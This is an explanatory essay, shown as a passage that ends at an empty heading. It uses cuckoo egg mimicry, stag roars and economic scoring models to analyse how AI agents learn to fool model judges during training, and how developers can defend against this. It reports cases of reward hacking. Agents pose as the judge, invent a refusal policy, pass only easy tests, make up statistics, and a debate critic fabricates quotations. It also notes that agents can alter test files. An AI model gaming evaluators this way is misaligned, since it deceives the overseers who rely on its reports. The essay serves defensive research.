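Cuckoos parasitize about 6 percent of warbler nests across Britain. At Davies's study sites, they parasitized 22 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1986. The warblers there accepted 97 percent of model eggs that resembled their own and 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs. A warbler feeding a cuckoo may have followed the best rule available, even though it appears to have made a mistake.

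The warblers also adjust how readily they reject eggs. When researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of good copies rose to 56 percent. At Wicken Fen in England, parasitism had fallen to 2–6 percent of nests by 1995–1997, and over the same decade the share of nests where warblers rejected a badly matched egg fell from 75 to 25 percent. Genes could hardly have changed that fast, so individual birds were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm, 1999) likewise found that, across four British populations, warblers rejected eggs more often where parasitism was more frequent.

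Tolerance can also be out of date. Brown-headed cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, spread across North America as people cleared its forests. Grassland birds that have long lived with cowbirds reject their eggs more than forest birds that met them recently, even though many of the forest birds would probably do better if they rejected the eggs. So an evaluator may be lenient because its threshold suits present conditions, or because nobody has checked the threshold since conditions changed.

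### Where to put the threshold

In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of acceptance thresholds. He built on signal detection theory, which engineers had developed to separate information from random noise. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review that Reeve co-wrote, explains that desirable and undesirable items overlap in appearance, so any threshold accepts some bad items or rejects some good ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

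Suppose an evaluator's scores for honest outputs average μ₁ and its scores for false ones average μ₀, both in bell curves with standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of outputs that are false, A the cost of accepting a false one and R the cost of rejecting an honest one. At the best threshold, an output is just as costly to accept as to reject, on average. For bell curves this gives

threshold = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln[pA / ((1 − p)R)].

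In the example below, honest outputs score 2 on average and false ones score 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds of error are equally bad. In the last two rows, the false outputs imitate honest ones better and score 1 on average.

| Situation | Threshold | False outputs accepted | Honest outputs rejected | All outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false, best threshold | −0.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 4% |
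| 50% false, threshold unchanged | −0.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 34% |
| 50% false, best threshold | 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Better mimicry, threshold unchanged | 1 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| Better mimicry, best threshold | 1.5 | 31% | 31% | 31% |

When only 5 percent of outputs are false, the best evaluator accepts two thirds of the false ones. This is rational, because with a threshold of 1 it would misjudge 16 percent of all outputs instead of 4 percent. But training rewards any output the evaluator accepts, so false outputs become more common, and with the same lenient threshold the evaluator then misjudges a third of all outputs. A developer who tuned a threshold on the answers of Lyu and colleagues' untrained agent, which rarely used the known tricks, would have had almost no reason to guard against them.

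In the last two rows, after the false outputs improve, moving the threshold to its new best position reduces the total error only from 33 to 31 percent. The evaluator has lost much of its ability to tell the two kinds of output apart (its AUC has dropped from 0.92 to 0.76), and no threshold can restore it.

Some of Wang's judges may have come to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 86 percent of wrong answers at a fixed threshold. If it still accepted 80 percent of correct ones, as it had before training, raising the threshold would have increased the share of wrong answers among those it accepted.

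When mimicry is good and cheating is rare, checking is almost pointless. If 5 percent of outputs are false and these score 1 on average, the best threshold is −1.44, which lets 99 percent of the false outputs pass. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports similar behaviour in these birds, which rejected most poorly matched eggs but accepted every egg from another female of their own species. This may be because a mistaken rejection would harm them more than a mistaken acceptance.

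### Choosing the costs and keeping the threshold current

In training, it seems sensible to treat accepting a false output as much worse than rejecting an honest one, because each accepted trick makes further tricks more likely. If it is ten times as bad, the best threshold in the first row rises to 0.68, from −0.47 when the two errors are equally bad. The evaluator then accepts 25 percent of false outputs and rejects 9 percent of honest ones. The ratio shouldn't be infinite, however, given how mistaken rejections affected Yue and Vance's agent.

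Reeve also distinguished guards from searchers. A guard bee has to judge each insect that arrives at the nest. A searcher, such as a female looking for a mate, can turn down one male and go on to the next, so she may lose little by a mistaken rejection. A developer who filters a large batch of answers for training examples is like the searcher, and can use a strict threshold as long as the batch contains other good answers. A judge that issues a verdict on every attempt during reinforcement learning is more like the guard.

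The theory has a good record of predicting what animals do. Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's paper, of which 45 had drawn a hypothesis from it. About 80 percent of those 45 reported results that agreed with the prediction, 9 percent disagreed and 11 percent agreed in part. However, more than three quarters of the predictions fitted the simplest guard model, and biologists may be less likely to publish failures.

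Threshold theory predicts that a paper wasp whose colonies suffer from a parasitic relative will become stricter about intruders. Instead, the wasps in parasitised colonies made more errors of both kinds, perhaps because the parasites interfered with their ability to discriminate. The theory doesn't account for a sender that can interfere in this way, as an agent sometimes can. Liu and colleagues' agent, for example, invented a policy and praised its own refusal, which changed what the judge took the task to be.

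A developer can update a model judge's threshold by checking a random sample of recent outputs against known answers and re-estimating p and the two score distributions. Human raters apply a threshold that the developer can't set directly. Scharf and colleagues suggest that an animal that happens to meet a series of undesirable individuals might become progressively stricter. If raters behave the same way, a week of only good work would make them lenient just as the agent was learning to mislead them. Adding outputs with known errors, at roughly the rate the developer expects errors to occur, might counteract this, but adding too many would make raters reject good work.

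Wang's and Zhou's results describe judges that did not adjust their thresholds, so it is unknown whether a moving threshold would have protected their agents. A direct test would train two copies of an agent against the same judge, reset the threshold regularly in one run, and compare accuracy at the end.

A stricter threshold may also lead to better fakes. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports an experiment in which experience with foreign eggs changed American robins' later decisions about whether to reject eggs. In a model of the evolutionary consequences, more learning led to stricter hosts and better mimicry by parasites. By the reasoning in the table, better mimicry would cancel part of the benefit of the stricter threshold.

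### Why strict hosts still feed the chick

Hosts that throw out odd eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick until it weighs six times as much as they do. The chick looks nothing like their own young, so mimicry can't explain why they feed it.

*Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (Lotem, 1993) proposed that hosts would do worse if they learned to recognise chicks. Hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If a cuckoo has laid in it, the bird learns the cuckoo's egg along with its own and accepts both kinds afterwards. The loss is limited because the bird still accepts its own eggs. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a bird that learned from it would take the cuckoo for its own young and reject its real young in every later year.

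A simplified calculation shows how strongly this counts against learning. If each brood has the same chance q of being a cuckoo, the chance that the first brood is genuine and a given later one is a cuckoo is q(1 − q). The reverse is equally likely. In the first case, a bird that learned from its first brood can refuse to feed the cuckoo, but its own eggs are already gone, so it saves only time and effort. In the reverse case, it abandons a healthy brood. Learning therefore does more harm than good at any rate of parasitism, unless refusing to feed a cuckoo is worth as much as raising a whole brood.

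The argument also fits parasites that grow up beside the host's young, because hosts can then learn from a mixed brood. Among the African *Vidua* finches, which live this way, parasitic chicks do mimic the mouth markings of their nestmates. *Ejecting chick cheats* objects that Lotem's model assumes learned recognition. Some hosts do reject parasitic chicks, and in many species even first-time breeders reject parasites, which suggests that they don't need to learn. Lotem may therefore have explained why learned recognition of chicks fails, but not the behaviour of all hosts.

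A human rater who is new to a task may learn what good work looks like from the first outputs they see, much as a bird may learn what its young look like from its first brood. If those outputs all come from a trained agent, the rater may take its style as the standard and mark down honest answers that look different. Starting raters on a mixed set, with the correct answers identified, removes the most obvious version of this risk. The same applies to the examples in a model judge's prompt.

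### When one cue makes up for another

Hosts don't reject the cuckoo chick, but they still have to decide how much to feed it. This decision is closer to what a reward model does, because it is a matter of degree and has no threshold to raise.

A cuckoo chick needs its begging call as well as its size to get enough food. Davies and colleagues put single blackbird and song thrush chicks, as heavy as a cuckoo chick, in reed warblers' nests, and the warblers fed them less than they would feed a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers fed these chicks as much as a cuckoo. The cuckoo's rapid call sounds like several chicks at once, and recordings of a whole brood of reed warbler chicks worked just as well.

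Reed warblers set their feeding rate by what they see as well as what they hear. A cuckoo chick shows them only one open mouth, and its call seems to make up for the missing ones (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999). *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar, 2017), which draws on an interview with Kilner, says the cuckoo exploits the host's sensory predispositions and so gets as much care as a normal brood.

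Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler nestlings, and the parents gave them no extra food. The cuckoo's bright red mouth is therefore not a supernormal stimulus, at least for these hosts, though biologists had often supposed it was.

A judge that adds up points has the same weakness as the warblers. Suppose it awards up to 5 points for a sound argument, 3 for clarity and 3 for completeness, and accepts any answer that scores at least 6. An answer with no sound argument can then pass on clarity and completeness alone. Requiring a minimum score on each item prevents this, but it also rejects more of the honest answers. If each of three checks independently rejects 5 percent of honest answers, together they reject about 14 percent. If each passes 40 percent of false answers, only about 6 percent pass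 all three. The 6 percent figure depends heavily on the checks being independent, and one confident paragraph could easily satisfy all of them.

Hosts combine cues when they inspect eggs. In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) studied Zambian warblers that the cuckoo finch parasitises. They swapped single eggs between nests of the same species and recorded which ones the owners threw out. Tawny-flanked prinias responded to differences in colour and in three aspects of pattern. Red-faced cisticolas used colour only when the contrast of the markings also differed. Hosts seemed to favour the features that their own parasite copies worst, so no feature was the best cue for every species.

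Hosts don't always find the best cue, however. Prinia eggs have fine scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs lack, but prinias don't seem to use this difference to identify the parasite's eggs. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* reports that when researchers painted scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs, prinias rejected them no less often.

To look for a neglected cue of this kind, a developer can fit two simple models to the features of recent outputs with known answers, one to predict whether an output is correct and the other to predict whether the evaluator accepts it. A feature that helps predict correctness but not acceptance is like the scribbles on prinia eggs, which the cuckoo finch probably lacks because prinias ignore them. Adding the feature to the judge's instructions should help at first, but an agent rewarded for it may soon learn to produce it. So it can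 be worth leaving one or two such features out of the reward and using them only to audit the agent.

### Eggs as signatures

Besides improving their judgement, hosts can defend themselves by making their own eggs harder to copy. In several African species, each female lays one type of egg all her life, and these types, which biologists call signatures, differ greatly between females. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* describes a good signature as one in which a female's own eggs vary little and differ from other females' eggs.

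Signatures can defeat an almost perfect mimic. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied the fork-tailed drongo and the African cuckoo. Cuckoo eggs span the whole range of drongo eggs, from plain white to blotched reddish-brown, and look so similar that the researchers sometimes overlooked one until it hatched. But a cuckoo's egg has to match the clutch in the particular nest where it is laid. The researchers swapped eggs between drongo nests to measure how much difference the birds tolerate, then simulated random pairings of drongo and cuckoo eggs. The simulation predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 percent of cuckoo eggs. In the field experiments, drongos rejected their own eggs only six times.

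Egg signatures work best when their features vary independently. Five features with two versions each can produce 32 kinds of egg, but only two kinds if the features always change together. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (Caves, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) compared 22 species of African warblers and weavers. The parasitised species had less predictable eggs than their unparasitised relatives, mainly because the eggs' features were less correlated. The individual features did not vary much more.

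Sharp discrimination and variable eggs seem to be alternative defences against parasitic eggs. In the two parasitised species that Spottiswoode and Stevens studied, prinias laid more varied eggs but discriminated less finely than red-faced cisticolas. In simulations with real cuckoo finch eggs, the two species rejected almost the same share, 49 and 52 percent.

The zitting cisticola does better than either. Its eggs fall into distinct categories, such as blue or white, with small speckles or large blotches. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, put foreign eggs in 90 nests. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed from their own in at least one category, and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched in every category. They rejected one of their own eggs only once. With real cuckoo finch eggs, the estimated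 rate of wrong acceptances was 15 percent, compared with 35 percent for prinias.

Dixit and colleagues present this as a challenge to the strict trade-off between the two errors. It may be more accurate to say that the trade-off holds for a given overlap between honest and false items, and that categories reduce the overlap. In the worked example, the categories would move the two averages apart. Judges might get a similar benefit from answering questions with definite answers, such as whether the program handles an empty file, instead of scoring quality from 1 to 10.

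Signatures are harder to apply to evaluators. A drongo can recognize its own eggs because it laid them, but an evaluator didn't write the honest answers it has to recognize. It can vary the examination instead. For a program, it could draw new tests for each attempt, whereas Wen and colleagues' programming agent always earned its reward from the two easiest tests. For an essay, a judge could use a few questions drawn at random from a long list that the agent never sees.

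Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure suggests that a trick that earned three rewards per training step would earn only about 0.6 if it succeeded against one in five of the possible question sets. That is well below the level at which tricks took hold in their runs.

But unlike a cuckoo, which can't redesign its egg after looking into the nest, an agent can tailor its answer to any question it sees or can guess. Choosing questions at random also doesn't stop a trick that works against all of them, as the invented policy did against each of Liu and colleagues' rewritten prompts. A single model probably keeps many of the same weaknesses when given different prompts, so a group of judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

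### Giving less weight to what the agent can fake

Some cues, such as the length of an answer, are informative but easy to fake. Relying fully on length would encourage agents to pad their answers, though ignoring it would waste information.

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight such a cue should get. Their examples are search engines, lenders and colleges, which all score people who know they are being scored. Each person has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The scorer sees only

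x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight the scorer gives to x and m is how easy x is to manipulate. The more x counts, the more people inflate it. Because they differ in gaming ability, the inflation also makes x a worse guide to quality.

In the simplest case, quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m = 1. With the best constant added to the score, the average squared error is

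(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the cost of making too little use of real quality, and the second is the noise from uneven gaming. The formula gives these errors once people have adapted to each weight:

| How the scorer chooses the weight | β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit repeatedly until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
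| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Refit once more, to data gathered at 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Using a weight fitted to clean data is no better than ignoring the cue. Repeated refitting removes most of the error. The best weight is lower still, because a small reduction from 0.68 hardly worsens the fit but reduces gaming.

Whoever sets the weight has to commit to it, because the right weight will always look too low once people have adapted to it. The last row shows why. At a weight of 0.59 there is less gaming, so x becomes more informative, and a statistician looking at the new data would correctly advise raising the weight to 0.74. The error would fall to 0.26 at first, then rise to 0.37 as people adapted to the new weight.

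For a reward model, the developer would do this by estimating how strongly length or formatting affects its scores, then reducing that effect below what the latest comparisons support. The developer could also tell raters to treat polish as weak evidence, even if polished answers have mostly been right. The developer would choose the size of the reduction before training and keep it even if new data seemed to justify giving length or formatting more weight.

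The argument for discounting x assumes that agents inflate it by different amounts. If everyone inflated x by the same amount, the scorer could subtract it, so an agent that pads every answer equally is less of a problem than one that pads unevenly. Frankel and Kartik also assume that the inflation is worthless. There is less reason to discount a feature that helps the reader, such as clear headings.

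How hard it is to game a cue matters most for trained agents. In the model, inflating x gets harder the further it goes, so a lower weight leads to less inflation. But an agent that loses nothing by adding another paragraph will keep adding them for any positive reward. A lower weight therefore helps only if something else limits the padding, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model or another part of the reward that padding would reduce.

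In the closest evidence from AI training, correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimisation with methods such as DPO. An agent that can no longer benefit from one easily produced cue may exploit another that nobody has discounted. But removing a cue's effect is different from reducing it, which is the better policy in the economic model. A developer could compare the two policies by training identical agents against three versions of a reward model, with the effect of length left unchanged, cut by a third or removed, and then checking how many of their answers were correct.

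## Giving the evaluator evidence the agent does not control

Discounting a cue limits what an agent can gain by faking it, but it also leaves the evaluator with less information. Evidence that the agent can't fake would be better. Some animals have this kind of evidence about each other, such as the roar of a red deer stag.

### What a stag can and cannot fake

The pitch of a stag's roar depends on how fast his vocal folds vibrate. The roar also has formants, which are resonances of the air between his larynx and his lips. Passilongo, Reby and colleagues (2013), in *Roaring High and Low*, explain that pitch is an unreliable guide to body size in several mammals. Scottish stags weigh about 121 kilograms and roar at around 112 hertz, while Corsican stags weigh only 88 kilograms but roar much lower, at around 30 hertz.

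Formants are more informative. If the vocal tract is treated as a simple tube, the gap between neighbouring formants is

gap = c / 2L,

where c is the speed of sound in the tract, about 350 metres per second, and L is the length of the tract. A length of 50 centimetres gives a gap of 350 hertz, and 70 centimetres gives 250. Body size limits the length of the tract, so a small stag has trouble sounding like a large one.

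Biologists call this kind of signal an index, because a physical link ties it to the quality it shows. Other signals stay honest because faking them would leave the signaller worse off. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, argue that the two explanations are compatible. Natural selection favours honest signals because dishonesty does the signaller more harm than good, and an index is one mechanism that keeps signals honest. An evaluator that relies on penalties needs the penalty for faking to stay larger than the gain, whereas one that relies on an index needs the physical link to hold.

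Animals can exaggerate even an index. Red deer stags pull the larynx down towards the breastbone as they roar, which lengthens the vocal tract and makes them sound bigger. Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, list similar "tricks" in many other species, including elongated windpipes in birds and air sacs in great apes. But in Scottish red deer, the spacing between formants when the tract is fully extended still indicates body size, presumably because anatomy limits how far any stag can lower its larynx. Females prefer roars with lower formants, and males guarding a group of females react more aggressively to them.

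Senders may exaggerate a trait more if it rose less steeply with quality to begin with. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, modelled a trait that already increased with quality before anyone used it as a signal. In their model, the exaggeration levels off at an amount inversely proportional to the slope of that relationship, so halving the slope doubles the exaggeration. By analogy, an evaluator should prefer evidence that differs sharply between good and bad work. For example, the number of unseen tests a program passes is usually better evidence than the length of its documentation.

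### Indices for an AI agent's work

The result of running a program is the nearest thing to an index, a signal the agent can't fake. The agent can describe the program as thoroughly tested, but the description doesn't change the result. The evaluator can check a claim about a document against the document itself. Wen and colleagues' reading agent made up statistics, and a rater with enough time could have found that they weren't in the text. The evaluator can check the answer to a maths problem by working it out.

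*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence developers use to reward models. Some of it comes from outside the model, including the results of running code, formal checks, game outcomes and observable changes in an environment. Developers can also reward a model for being certain or for giving the same answer several times. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more open to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

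An agent can pass these checks without doing the task well. Wen and colleagues' programming agent passed the two tests it was rewarded for passing and still wrote bad programs. If an agent can write to the test files, it can also change the tests, and then nothing limits how good its work appears. So the developer should keep tests, source documents and grading code out of the agent's reach. The evaluator also has to run the tests rather than rely on the agent's report that they passed, which could be false.

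### Why more judges add little

Running a check is often expensive or impossible, so developers commonly have several model judges vote instead. Like separate checks on one answer, voting works well only if the judges' errors are independent.

In practice their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

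n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. This matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. A developer who fills a panel with the best available models may therefore get less variety than one who doesn't.

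*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse result. Its panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about two independent votes, and adding judges brought almost no benefit. The judges classified how one sentence relates to another, using items that 100 people had each labelled.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a cheaper type of judge. The median verdict of a jury did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of graded answers. In 82 of the 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median of the three language models was the same wrong answer.

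Those experiments used ordinary answers. Panels have more trouble rejecting wrong answers from an agent that has trained against a judge. Zhou showed the self-trained agent's wrong answers to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. The strictest judge alone accepted 57 percent after training, so adding the other two lowered acceptance by less than two percentage points. Across the three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65 percent after training.

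Training the agent against the panel itself raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent, and the agent's accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

### The shared blind spot

Zhou explains these results with a simple model. Suppose each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, and the chance that it accepts a wrong answer never falls as plausibility rises. Let s be plausibility, and let qᵢ(s) be judge i's chance of accepting a wrong answer with that plausibility. Even if the judges are independent in every other respect, the chance that they all accept is

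average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁)(average of q₂)(average of q₃).

The left side is larger because the answers that fool one judge tend to be the answers that fool the others.

For example, suppose that half of an agent's wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing. Each of three judges accepts 20 percent of the clumsy ones and 80 percent of the convincing ones. Training then makes all the wrong answers convincing:

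| Rule for accepting an answer | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 80% |
| Two of three judges | 50% | 90% |
| All three judges | 26% | 51% |

If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, they would have unanimously accepted only 12.5 percent of the wrong answers before training. After training, the majority vote is worse than a single judge.

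Zhou proves a more general result about any rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, such as majority vote, an average with a threshold, or unanimity. Under any such rule, making a wrong answer more plausible never lowers its chance of passing, and a wrong answer that fools every judge will pass. The choice of rule affects how plausible a wrong answer must look, but an agent that keeps getting more convincing will eventually pass under any of these rules.

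The proof doesn't apply to a judge that responds to something other than plausibility. If a panel accepts a program only when every member agrees, one member that runs the program can reject it even when the other members wrongly accept it. Panels also help somewhat when no agent has trained against them. On ordinary programs from an untrained agent, Zhou's strictest judge accepted 26 percent of wrong programs, while a panel that had to be unanimous accepted 16 percent. That 16 percent is still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

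Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes a panel's members share, then choosing the voting rule before applying it to new data. If the panel will be used in training, those examples should include answers from a trained agent, because the members may share different mistakes on those answers than on ordinary ones.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

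Zhou tried to get a judge to look beyond whether an answer seemed plausible, using a prompt that told it to work out the answer independently and reject the agent's answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers.

Zhou then made the same judge write down its own final answer, compare it with the agent's, and accept the agent's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the agent's answer throughout. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, and a Llama judge's rate was 3.5 percent.

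The 1.2 percent comes from a set of 128 questions. The agent got about 90 of them wrong, so the rate represents roughly one mistaken acceptance. On all 1,319 test questions, Zhou hid the agent's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The false-positive rate was again about 1 percent, and the judge accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

A judge that commits independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the agent. That can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes, so

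false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy).

The judge solved about 93 percent of the problems, which puts the limit at 7 percent. The judge that was only told to solve the problem exceeded that limit tenfold, so its verdicts must have depended on the answer it was checking, which Zhou calls anchoring.

A developer can test any judge for anchoring by having it solve some problems alone, then checking whether it accepts an agent's wrong answers more often than it made mistakes on its own. Both rates should be measured on problems the agent got wrong, since those may also be harder for the judge.

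Zhou attributes the improvement to the order in which the judge works. But the rule for accepting answers also changed. The first judge gave a score, while the second had to produce a matching answer, so some of the benefit may have come from replacing a judgement with a comparison. Under either explanation, the second judge had its own answer to compare with the agent's.

The method also worked as a reward. In three training runs, a judge that solved the problems blind accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The agent's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the reward prevented exploitation but did not make the agent better at mathematics.

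### When the judge can't solve the problem

The limit on false positives depends on the judge's ability, so a weak judge gets little protection. On the coding problems where Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit first reduced the judge–truth gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. The gap was also 23 points when a 14-billion-parameter judge committed first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points.

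A weak judge would also hold back a stronger agent. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it will reject the agent's correct answers to every problem the judge gets wrong. The agent would then learn to reproduce the judge's answers, including its mistakes. This could be a particular problem when the agent and judge come from the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes from the start.

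Committing to an answer first therefore works best on problems that the judge can already solve, where developers could almost use the judge's answers as an answer key. But an agent at the limit of its ability needs a judge that can recognise a correct answer it could not have found itself.

### Debate training

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a specific objection. It might miss a division by zero in a long proof but recognise the error once someone points to the line. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed using this ability to train AI systems through debates in which two players try to convince a judge.

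Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea on problems similar to those in the AIME. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, meaning training on the verdicts of a model judge. Each debate had three steps:

1. The solver wrote a solution to the problem.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct.

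The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, with a different prompt for each, and was trained on both. In either role, it could reason privately before writing.

The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 67 percent of the problems. The agent started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. This setup imitates a developer using an older model to train a better one. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

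For comparison, they trained one agent on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the true answers. On problems not used in training, peak accuracy was 72.6 percent for the agent without a critic, 74.7 percent for the agent trained by debate and 77.3 percent for the agent trained on true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two agents.

The two-point difference is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

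The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. A developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training, so in practice the agent without a critic could easily end up well below 72.6 percent.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If 70 percent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones scores 0.61. If it starts accepting 90 percent of wrong answers too, its score drops to 0. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

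Without a critic, the agent learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. About 90 percent of its outputs contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The agent trained by debate still took mathematical shortcuts but did not learn to pose as the judge or an opponent.

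Slower learning may explain part of debate's stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Debate's higher peak and the difference in behaviour suggest that the critic also helped. A run without a critic, slowed by the same amount, would be a fairer comparison.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

The critique is evidence outside the solver's control, but the critic controls it and also gains by misleading the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, because if the critic nearly always wins, the solver earns about the same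 for right and wrong solutions, so it has little reason to be right.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for going over. All three limits worked. But a short critique may leave out detail the judge needs to understand a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Telling the critic to be honest did not help. One prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Training produced the same behaviour with both prompts. The critic often conceded early on but rarely later. It found some real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

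Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who defends a client whether or not the client is guilty. Accepting some dishonesty seems reasonable as long as false objections fail more often than true ones.

A weaker judge makes this harder to ensure. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver write a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. A rebuttal did not improve the normal judge's accuracy.

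A critic that is right may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to sway.

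Simpler changes failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one. Having the solver write short, numbered steps was supposed to make errors easier to spot, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### Conflicting evidence on debate

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and got a different result. Accuracy rose, but the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

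Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because Wells and colleagues had to weaken their agent, which could already solve most of its problems, by restricting its reasoning. The critic having the last word probably isn't the explanation, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The strict cap on critiques may matter more. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with the same cap would test this.

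Both experiments show that accuracy can rise under debate, but their results differ on whether the judge remains reliable. A developer who needs only a better solver might tolerate a judge that rejects many correct solutions, as long as correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones. Such a judge is too unreliable for a developer who also wants to use its verdicts to monitor the agent.

It's also unclear how much the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. But they cite work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by picking the best of several outputs. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic added little.

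The judge's ability also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used code, logic and maths tasks to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its own answer. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a related game and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully designed the rewards to fit the theory.

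### Tasks without a checkable answer

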